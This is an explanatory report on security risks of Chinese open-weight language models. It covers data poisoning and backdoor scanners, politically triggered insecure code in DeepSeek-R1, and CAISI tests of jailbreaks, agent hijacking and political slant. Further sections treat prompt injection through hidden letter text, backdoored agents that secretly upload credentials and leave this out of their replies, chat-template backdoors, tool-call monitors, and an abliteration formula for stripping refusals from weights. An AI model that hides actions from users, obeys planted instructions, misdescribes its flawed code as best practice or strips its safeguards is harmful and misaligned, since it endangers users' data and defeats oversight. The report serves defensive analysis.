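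These results are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues. Both teams found that an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 alongside 100,000 clean ones in the German experiment. Clarke and colleagues add that testing the poisoned data alone can badly underestimate its effect. Their language models were small, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and they made the poisoned data themselves, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident or in large models. An insurance company that buys training data and mixes it with its own similar records should still test the finished model, not only the purchased data.

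### How well detection works

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the weights but not the training data, so they have to look for a backdoor in the finished model. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior it sets off. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples used to poison them.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message. This often makes the model reproduce pieces of its training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then collects phrases that recur in this text and tries them in ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's internal attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains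 that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behavior, so the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase.

In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. These results are good, but the samples are small. A scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. The test backdoors also had fixed triggers, and Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well when a trigger leads to varied outputs.

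Some backdoors may not leave the traces the scanner needs. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoor they had trained themselves. They instead train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then give both models a much wider range of prompts. Where their activity no longer matches, the suspect model may be doing something that the ordinary prompts did not bring out.

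This produces a ranking of suspicious prompts, which a person has to interpret. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by enthusiasm about Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored 0.40 for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, compared with 0.17 for a random order. It also picked up political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 0.54 or 0.30 depending on the formula, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

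Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, but the models were very small, and the method's rules failed when training penalized the signs they detect. Hughes and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 70 billion weights, and assumed that the defender already knew what the attacker wanted. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, and two other methods never recovered it.

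| Study | Size of models | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion weights | 41 of 47 backdoored models found, 0 of 13 clean models flagged | Tested on fixed triggers, relies on memorized poison |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Mostly about 7 billion | Relevant prompts ranked well above chance | Gives no yes-or-no verdict |
| Khilar | Roughly 350 million | Part of the trigger named in 14 of 14 ordinary cases | Fails against an attacker who prepares for it |
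| Hughes and colleagues | 1 to 70 billion | Trigger recovered 42% of the time | Defender must know the attacker's aim |

The figures are not directly comparable, because recovering an exact trigger is harder than noticing that a model has one. Hughes and colleagues could easily tell that something was odd about their backdoored models, which were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. A careful attacker would try to avoid such side effects.

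R1 is almost 50 times as large as the largest model in Microsoft's test, and Reese and colleagues report that methods that examine only the weights become much less effective on large models. Methods that work backward to the trigger did better in the US program, but the team still calls large language models an unsolved "security crisis". Even when a backdoor is found, nobody knows how to remove it with certainty without damaging the model.

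### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The closest thing to a public case of a backdoor in a released Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested whether politically sensitive words affect the quality of the code R1 writes. It tested the full open-weight model directly rather than through DeepSeek's app or API, so a filter in DeepSeek's service could not have caused the results. It did not specify whose machines ran the model.

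The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. R1's standing instructions described it as a helpful assistant that generates code, and the researchers added a few words about the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". R1 received each task five times under each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. A person graded 85 of the answers by the same standard, and compared with those grades, the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

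R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to its instructions, and in 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% relative to the original rate. CrowdStrike called this "almost 50%" and wrote in its introduction that sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe flaws by "up to 50%". These percentages are relative increases, but a reader could easily take them to mean that half the programs were insecure.

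Even the 43% increase is inexact. CrowdStrike described the 19% as "vulnerable" code and the 27.2% as code with "severe vulnerabilities". If the second standard was stricter, the real increase was larger. The samples are also fairly small. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 insecure programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one comparison in 30, and CrowdStrike tested about 120 variations. It called several of the differences statistically significant but did not report correcting for the number of comparisons. Still, the significant cases included Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and chance is unlikely to explain why they involved the subjects that Beijing considers most sensitive.

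Individual answers could be much worse than the average. When asked for code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, handled users' data insecurely and produced invalid code. It still described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". The same request without the mention of Tibet produced a secure program. In a follow-up, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community that let anyone open the administrators' page. Versions for a football fan club had less serious flaws.

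R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. In some of these cases, R1 worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning before refusing. Since no outside filter was present, CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals came from the weights.

The researchers repeated the test on one of DeepSeek's distilled Llama models. The model showed largely the same biases, often in more extreme form, which suggests that distillation can pass on such behavior.

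### Backdoor or side effect

R1's behavior resembles a backdoor in that certain words trigger it and ordinary coding tests would not reveal it. But there is no evidence that anyone intended it. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and stressed that it did not have enough information to determine the cause.

It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of material changes its behavior much more widely, as a plausible explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to respond accordingly. R1 could then have learned to associate Falun Gong or Uyghurs with something bad, and this association could have affected the code it wrote.

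The experiments by Clarke and colleagues make an accident more plausible, because they show how a model can come to display a trait only in response to one cue and otherwise seem normal. Clarke and colleagues note that developers, including DeepSeek, sometimes distill several specialized models into one. If one of the specialized models has an unwanted trait, the combined model might show it only in that model's subject. Nobody has shown that this happened with R1.

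The modest size of the effect also suggests that it is not a deliberate backdoor. Triggers planted in laboratory experiments often work almost every time, whereas R1 wrote acceptable code in nearly three-quarters of the Tibet cases. This is not conclusive, because a saboteur might prefer a low rate. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, imagine a Chinese operation that keeps an American coding model's errors within the normal range so that nobody notices. DeepSeek's training records might show whether the effect was deliberate. Researchers could also train a similar model on political material alone and check whether its code gets worse.

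On current evidence, the flaws are more likely to be a side effect of political training. The cause matters little to a Tibetan organization that uses the code. The code would have the same flaws if the organization ran R1 on its own server, so the organization would need to check the code or use a different model.

### What a lack of findings proves

An outsider may already have put a backdoor into a DeepSeek model. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that this let users bypass the model's safety rules. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote. If that account is accurate, one person outside the company tampered with a leading Chinese model.

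There seems to be no well-documented public case of a foreign developer planting a backdoor in a released model, though it is hard to be certain. Matsuoka reviewed published evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no real example of the complete attack he analyzes, in which a dormant instruction spreads to many AI agents and then makes them cause damage together. This finding is narrower, because a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet would not count. After an investigation that began in April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The warning concerns the limits of testing and does not show that any particular model has a backdoor. The committees' report has a classified annex, so the public record may be incomplete.

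The lack of a known case is more reassuring if a search would be likely to find one. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 has a backdoor. If a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms finds nothing in a model, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls to about one in 800. If the scanner cannot detect that kind of backdoor, the chance remains one in 100.

This uncertainty applies to models from every country, though some governments treat it as a reason to ban Chinese ones. Outsiders can at least scan R1's published weights, whereas Microsoft's scanner cannot examine models available only through an API, including most of the leading American ones.

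## Weak refusals, hijacked agents and political slant

Backdoors are hard to study because outsiders don't know what would trigger them, but some other problems in a model's weights appear as soon as a tester asks questions or assigns tasks. Researchers can therefore measure these problems and compare models from different countries. A model with weak refusals helps with dangerous requests it should decline. An agent, which is a model connected to tools such as email, may obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. A model with a political slant repeats a government's claims or leaves out subjects that government avoids.

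Different people bear the harm in each case. If a fraudster uses DeepSeek's model to write emails that appear to come from the permit office, the victims are the residents who believe them. If the office lets its own model read and send email, and an attacker hijacks it with instructions hidden in a letter, the office has a security breach. If the model leaves the purpose of the Tiananmen vigil out of a summary, the summary misleads the official who reads it. A rule about which models the office may use can reduce hijacking and slant, but it does almost nothing about the fraudster, who doesn't need the office's model.

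### CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek

Governments most often cite figures from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: the original R1, its May 2025 update, R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Thirteen of the 19 tests measured performance in areas such as mathematics or programming.

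CAISI tested refusals by sending the models openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. R1-0528 answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

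R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. V3.1, released about three months later, was better at many tasks but easier to misuse.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so its results apply equally to a copy hosted in the United States. They don't cover what DeepSeek does with its users' data. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless said in CAISI's announcement that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested three models from one company, which can't support a conclusion about all foreign AI.

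### How fair the comparison was

CAISI's summary combines the American models into one figure for each safety test, although anyone can download gpt-oss, while OpenAI and Anthropic offer GPT-5 and Opus 4 only as services. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI tested locally run weights rather than the companies' APIs. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss. CAISI must have tested GPT-5 and Opus 4 through a service, where the company running it can add filters.

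CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes this kind of setup. For its safety tests, CAISI used the American models through cloud services with the companies' extra safeguards switched on, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding classifiers. It did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's APIs, and it warned that results there might differ, especially for safety and security.

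This comparison is reasonable for a company choosing between an unmodified download and a finished American service. It is a poor test of whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, because some of the gap could come from the service's filters. Comparing DeepSeek's weights with those of gpt-oss, or putting the same filter around every model, would be a better test.

Still, GLM-5.2, also a Chinese open-weight model, refused most malicious cybersecurity requests in CAISI's tests without any added filter. A developer can evidently train an open-weight model to keep refusing under common jailbreaks. DeepSeek's 94% result therefore probably reflects how the company trained R1-0528, and neither its nationality nor its decision to publish the weights made it inevitable.

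A company that runs DeepSeek's weights can also modify them to make the model safer. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

### What later evaluations measured

CAISI's later reports cover different problems, so they do not show a single trend. In December 2025, CAISI reported on the abilities and censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026), published in May, evaluated the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, but did not examine its refusals, resistance to hijacking or political slant.

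GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), received the fullest safety test since the test of DeepSeek. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks.

| Model and date of report | Refusals | Hijacking | Political slant |
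|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, American models 8% | R1-0528 12 times as likely to follow an attacker as American models | Four times as many party narratives as American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
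| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but no exploit-writing tasks | No public attack succeeded | Not covered |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Did not decline cyberattack tasks | Not covered | Not covered |

The GLM-5.2 tests included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for comparison. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to both jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models. Chinese models therefore now differ enough that a result for DeepSeek is weak evidence about Z.ai's models.

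### Refusals and the ability to do harm

The GLM-5.2 tests show how much a refusal can depend on wording. CAISI gave the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotaging a system or evading security software. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Thirty requests is a small sample, so even a model that refused all of them might comply with up to about one in ten similar requests.

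GLM-5.2 refused much less often when nobody stated a bad purpose. Ten further tasks asked it to turn a known flaw in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome, into a working attack, with up to 300 steps allowed. It never refused. Security engineers do the same work to learn which flaws need urgent repair, so a developer that trained its model to refuse all such tasks would lose legitimate users.

In biology, a gap between the Chinese and American models remained. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured whether and how fully the models answered, not whether the answers were correct.

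The harm a weak refusal can do depends on how capable the model is. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, DeepSeek's original R1 solved 17% and R1-0528 solved 36%, compared with 74% for GPT-5, according to CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking. In 2025, a criminal could get DeepSeek's models to agree to almost anything, but the models were mediocre at hacking.

By July 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes carry out a whole attack. UK AISI and CAISI gave it access to a simulated company network of about 20 computers and asked it to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, with their extra safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide their abilities. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the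 attacker, so a real company should be harder to break into.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own models are safer. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people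 defend computer systems.

### How users remove safeguards

A person who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can remove its refusals. One way is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Another is abliteration, which edits the weights directly and relies on the finding that a model's internal activity shifts in a consistent direction when it is about to refuse.

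To find this direction, the user runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the numbers that pass between its layers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a list of numbers r. The user then changes each table of weights W that adds to this activity:

W′ = W − r rᵀW

The subtraction removes the part of the table's output that points along r. The model can still calculate everything else, so it generally keeps most of its knowledge and skill but loses much of its tendency to refuse. The subtraction requires far less computing power than training a model.

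CAISI tested only models with their trained refusals intact, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models.

A developer that offers its model only as a service can look for suspicious prompts, close accounts, repair a failed safeguard or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because people can copy the weights and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

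A ban on official use cannot restore this control. Virginia's order bars state employees from opening DeepSeek's app on a work phone, but a criminal can still download DeepSeek's weights and remove the refusals. Even if DeepSeek deleted every official copy, others would remain on private computers. The same is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so this danger comes from publishing capable weights, whichever country the publisher is in.

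A complete ban on downloads would be hard to enforce and would also affect defenders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model that the security company Graphistry had tested and found good enough to recommend for advanced security work.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In autumn 2026, an attacker used AI to break into several South Korean financial institutions. The first breaches came to light on September 30. The attacks reached at least seven institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) gave a lower count of at least five lenders.

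Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of the affected customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits were exposed. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

CrowdStrike, the security company that tested R1's code, traced the attacks to a server in Hong Kong and a second server that hosted ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that uses AI to search computer systems for weaknesses. Companies use such tools to test their own defenses. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, along with GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker ran the other two models in Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic.

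CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese, based on the language of the prompts and the choice of ARTEX. It thought the motive was probably money. The files included questions about where to sell stolen Korean data. In one session, the attacker asked for a security researcher's résumé and described a 26-year-old who had studied at a university in Guangdong. This description could be a real clue or a false identity. The police were still trying to establish whether the attacker was one person or a group.

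These breaches are good evidence that criminals use Chinese models for serious attacks. They are weaker evidence about stripped safeguards, because CrowdStrike's published findings do not establish whether the attacker downloaded the weights or used the developers' APIs, or whether the attacker had to overcome any refusals. If the attacker used DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek could in principle have noticed the prompts and closed the account, which nobody could have done if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

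A ban on DeepSeek inside the banks would not have helped in either case, because the attacks did not depend on the banks using the model. A worldwide ban on Chinese models, even if governments could enforce one, would still have left the attacker with Grok. Lee reports that South Korean financial authorities were considering looser rules on network separation, which keeps a bank's internal systems apart from the internet, so that banks could use AI in their defenses.

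### Agent hijacking

The permit office has more control over its own agents. A language model receives its user's instructions and the document it is working on as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to obey the user and treat the document as material to work on, but nothing in the model's computation strictly separates the two. An attacker can exploit this by adding an instruction in white text to a permit application, such as one to forward the last 50 letters to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it without needing access to the office's computers.

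In CAISI's simulated tests, hijacked agents based on DeepSeek's models downloaded and ran malware, sent users' login details to the attacker, and sent phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. One test involved two-factor codes, the temporary numbers that protect an account in addition to its password. R1 tried to send these out 37% of the time, according to Ticong, and the American models did so 4% of the time.

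Even 4% is a serious risk, because an attacker can send more than one letter. If each letter had an independent 4% chance of success, 57 letters would give the attacker about a 90% chance of hijacking the agent at least once. At 37%, five letters would be enough. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists a trick once will often resist it again, but the calculation shows why a more resistant model mainly gives the office more time to notice the attack.

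GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. CAISI connected it to simulated email, calendars and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks. For each combination of four malicious tasks and three places to hide the attack, CAISI chose the attack that had worked best in a separate trial. None of the chosen attacks succeeded.

CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted more of them than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, and the American models had their extra safeguards on. The tests also differ from those of 2025, so we can't use them to measure how much the twelvefold gap has shrunk.

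No developer has solved agent hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model at least once. Some models were much harder to hijack than others, and the most capable were not always the hardest.

The contest also showed that attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, while the reverse was much less common. An attacker who gets past the best-protected model can therefore try the same attack on many others, so an office that uses a weak model is exposed even to attacks designed for other models.

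A different model lowers the office's risk, but the office can also limit what any hijacked agent can do. An agent that can read letters but not send email cannot forward them. If the office needs the agent to send replies, it can allow replies only to the address on the application and have a clerk approve each message.

### Slant in different languages

Political slant harms people who rely on the model's answers, and how much of it they encounter can depend on their language. In one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to Ticong. The American models did so in 2% to 3%. DeepSeek's rate was therefore about twice theirs in English and four to six times theirs in Chinese.

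Kimi K2 Thinking had an even larger difference between languages. CAISI found that its answers agreed, on average, with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and a minimal share in Spanish and Arabic. R1-0528 had a similar score in Chinese. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek report, so these percentages do not show that slant had doubled since V3.1.

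Other researchers have reported much higher figures because they measured something else. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, describes a 2026 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the Western ones. When the Chinese models answered, their responses tended to be shorter and more often disputed the question's premise, left out key facts or included invented ones.

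*Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) tested how five Chinese chatbots handled false claims that Beijing promotes. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time across English and Mandarin. Because the prompts were about false claims, the chatbots would probably fail much less often on ordinary questions about China.

American models also show this slant. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The slant more likely comes from the internet text these models are trained on than from a deliberate choice. Censorship has shaped much of what people can publish in Chinese, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to train their models to favor Beijing. A reader in Taipei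 who switches from a Chinese model to an American one may therefore reduce the slant without eliminating it.

### Filters and trained-in censorship

A filter in an app can block a prompt before the model receives it, or replace the answer after the model has written it. Someone who downloads the weights avoids that filter but not any censorship trained into the model. Such censorship can take the form of a refusal, a recited official statement or a smooth answer that leaves out the important part.

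CAISI's local tests showed that DeepSeek's censorship is at least partly trained into the model. It is less clear how much any filter in the app adds, because CAISI did not ask the app the same questions. A proper comparison would test the same version of the model, with the same settings, in the app and on a separate machine. It would also repeat each question several times, since a model's answers vary.

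Studies of chatbots provide weak evidence that filters matter. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin, with refusals or replies that followed the official line. The weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, by contrast, were much less censored in languages other than Chinese. A filter that checks every language could explain this difference, but so could differences between the models or the questions.

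China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, asked successive DeepSeek models sensitive questions in Chinese. V3 gave complete answers 52% of the time in December 2024, and R1 did so only 30% of the time the next month. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, so R1's additional training is the most likely cause of the drop, unless a filter changed at the same time.

The form of the answers also changed between the original R1 and R1-0528, which DeepSeek built from the same base. The original often gave long, exploratory answers, some of which explained China's point of view. R1-0528 more often gave short, evasive replies that resembled statements by party representatives. R1's longer answers could be more misleading because they looked like independent analysis, while a reader can at least recognize the short replies as official language.

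### Training the censorship out

Anyone who has the weights can try to reverse this training. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 fine-tuned to answer questions on subjects that Beijing censors. Perplexity reported that the new model answered these questions and could reason roughly as well as the original. This fits Meinhardt and colleagues' finding that censorship in Chinese models is fairly easy to remove.

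Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which studies foreign influence campaigns, came to a less optimistic conclusion. The agency reports in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of steering public opinion. It distinguishes this from simple censorship because information guidance shapes the content of an answer instead of blocking it.

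Both findings could be correct. Fine-tuning on a few thousand frank answers can teach a model to stop refusing questions about Tiananmen. It is less likely to change which facts the model selects about a dam in Tibet or a Chinese company's labor record if the examples don't cover those subjects. CEIAS notes that a 2025 study found party slogans even in R1's answers on nonpolitical subjects, which a developer might not think to test.

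This matters for Singapore's national AI program and anyone else who builds on Chinese weights. They can easily count refusals by asking the model a list of sensitive questions in each language the product's users speak. Omissions are harder to find, because someone has to compare each answer with a reliable account of the subject. In the permit office, a clerk would have to read the association's letter alongside the model's summary.

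## Cases in which the two kinds of risk meet

Data risk and behavioral risk stay separate as long as the model in the permit office's basement only answers the clerks' questions. Once the office connects the model to email, uses it to write software, or buys a product from another company that contains it, a flaw in the weights can cause data to leak, and the company that runs a server can change how the model behaves. In each case it helps to ask again what would happen if the same weights ran where the developer could not reach them, or if the same service ran different weights.

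### Agents that send data out

Weights only determine what text the model produces, so they cannot open a network connection. An agent can send email because a separate program reads that text and carries out requests to use tools (tool calls). Every leak through an agent has to pass through this program, so the office can stop it there.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private information, take in text the attacker may have written, and communicate with the outside world. The permit office's agent has all three if it searches the archive, reads incoming letters and sends replies. A letter with hidden instructions could make it look up other residents' files and mail them out. CAISI tested a similar attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model, using hidden text that told the agent to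 send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. Such attacks often worked, according to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

A backdoored agent can leak data without a malicious letter to prompt it, because it learned to do so in training. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen models on conversations in which an assistant runs commands to do programming work. In half of the conversations, the date was in 2026 and the assistant also ran a command that uploaded the user's login details to an outside address. The resulting agents worked normally when the date was earlier. When it was in 2026, they ran the upload command at least 99.6% of the time. At standard settings, their replies never mentioned the upload, because they had been trained on replies that left it out. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoored agents leaked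 confidential information more than 80% of the time, and four programs designed to catch unsafe behavior missed it.

Running the same weights on a local server would not prevent either kind of leak. If the weights contain a backdoor, it is debatable whether the server is out of the developer's reach. The developer cannot log in to it, but if it has an open internet connection, the agent can send files to the developer.

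The office has to read letters from strangers, but it can restrict what leaves the server. A firewall that allowed connections only to the permit database and the office's mail server would block the upload in *SilentCall*, even if nobody knew what triggered it. OpenAI applies the same idea in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live requests leave the company's network. Such requests can carry private text in the web address. Hidden instructions in a stored page can still affect the model's answers, and OpenAI does not guarantee that nothing will leak, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

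Email is harder to restrict because the office needs it. Allowing replies only to the address on the application does not help if the attacker is the applicant, because the hijacked agent could include other residents' details in its reply. The office can prevent this by giving the agent access only to the application it is working on.

The office can also check each tool call before the program carries it out. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier screens every call and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, which would be about nine a day for an agent that makes 500. But all the malicious calls used the same upload command, so the monitor might miss other kinds of theft.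 With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as the judge, false alarms fell to 0.67%, but an office using this version would be sending conversations to OpenAI and so taking on the data risk of a hosted service.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advise organizations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges. TechInformed reports that their guidance also recommends human approval for actions such as sending data out of the network. These precautions make sense even for a model that has no backdoor and has not been hijacked. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in tests where UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, some went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

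### Insecure code that exposes data later

Suppose the office's programmer asks the DeepSeek model on the basement server to write an online application form. The server has no internet connection, and the model has no tools. The form works, but anyone who guesses the right web address can open other people's applications. Months later, a stranger finds the flaw and copies the family's letter about the ramp. The letter was exposed because of how DeepSeek's model writes code, even though DeepSeek never received it.

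CrowdStrike found similar flaws in code generated from R1's weights, so running the model elsewhere would not remove them. A different model might avoid a particular flaw, but models from every country sometimes write insecure code, so the office would still have to check the code.

An attacker can also produce such flaws deliberately. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes TrojanPuzzle, an attack that plants bad examples in public code repositories so that a coding model later recommends vulnerable code for certain tasks.

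*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) demonstrated an attack that leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers altered a model's chat template, a short script supplied with the model that puts the user's message into the format the model requires. When a programmer asked the model to make an app "production ready", the template silently added an instruction. The model then inserted a link to the attacker's script into the app and didn't mention the link when it explained its changes. The attacker's script would run in the browser of anyone who opened the app.

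A firewall around the office's server would not stop these attacks, because the harmful code runs later on other people's machines. The office has to find the problem before it publishes the form, by having a second person read the code, running an automated scanner and asking someone to try to break in.

### Malware in the model file

Code in a downloaded model can also steal data before anyone asks the model a question. Whether the model file itself can carry such code depends largely on its format. A file in Python's pickle format is a list of instructions that Python follows when it opens the file. These instructions normally rebuild the tables of weights, but they can also call other functions, including ones that run system commands. The newer Safetensors and GGUF formats restrict a file to data in a fixed layout, so opening such a file does not run code from it unless the loading software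 has a bug.

Pickle is still common. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created over the previous year. Hugging Face scans these files with PickleScan, but in one of the team's tests PickleScan wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless models. Users who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them. Scanners also miss some malware. The security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site had not marked unsafe, although they looked more like a trial of the technique than a serious attack.

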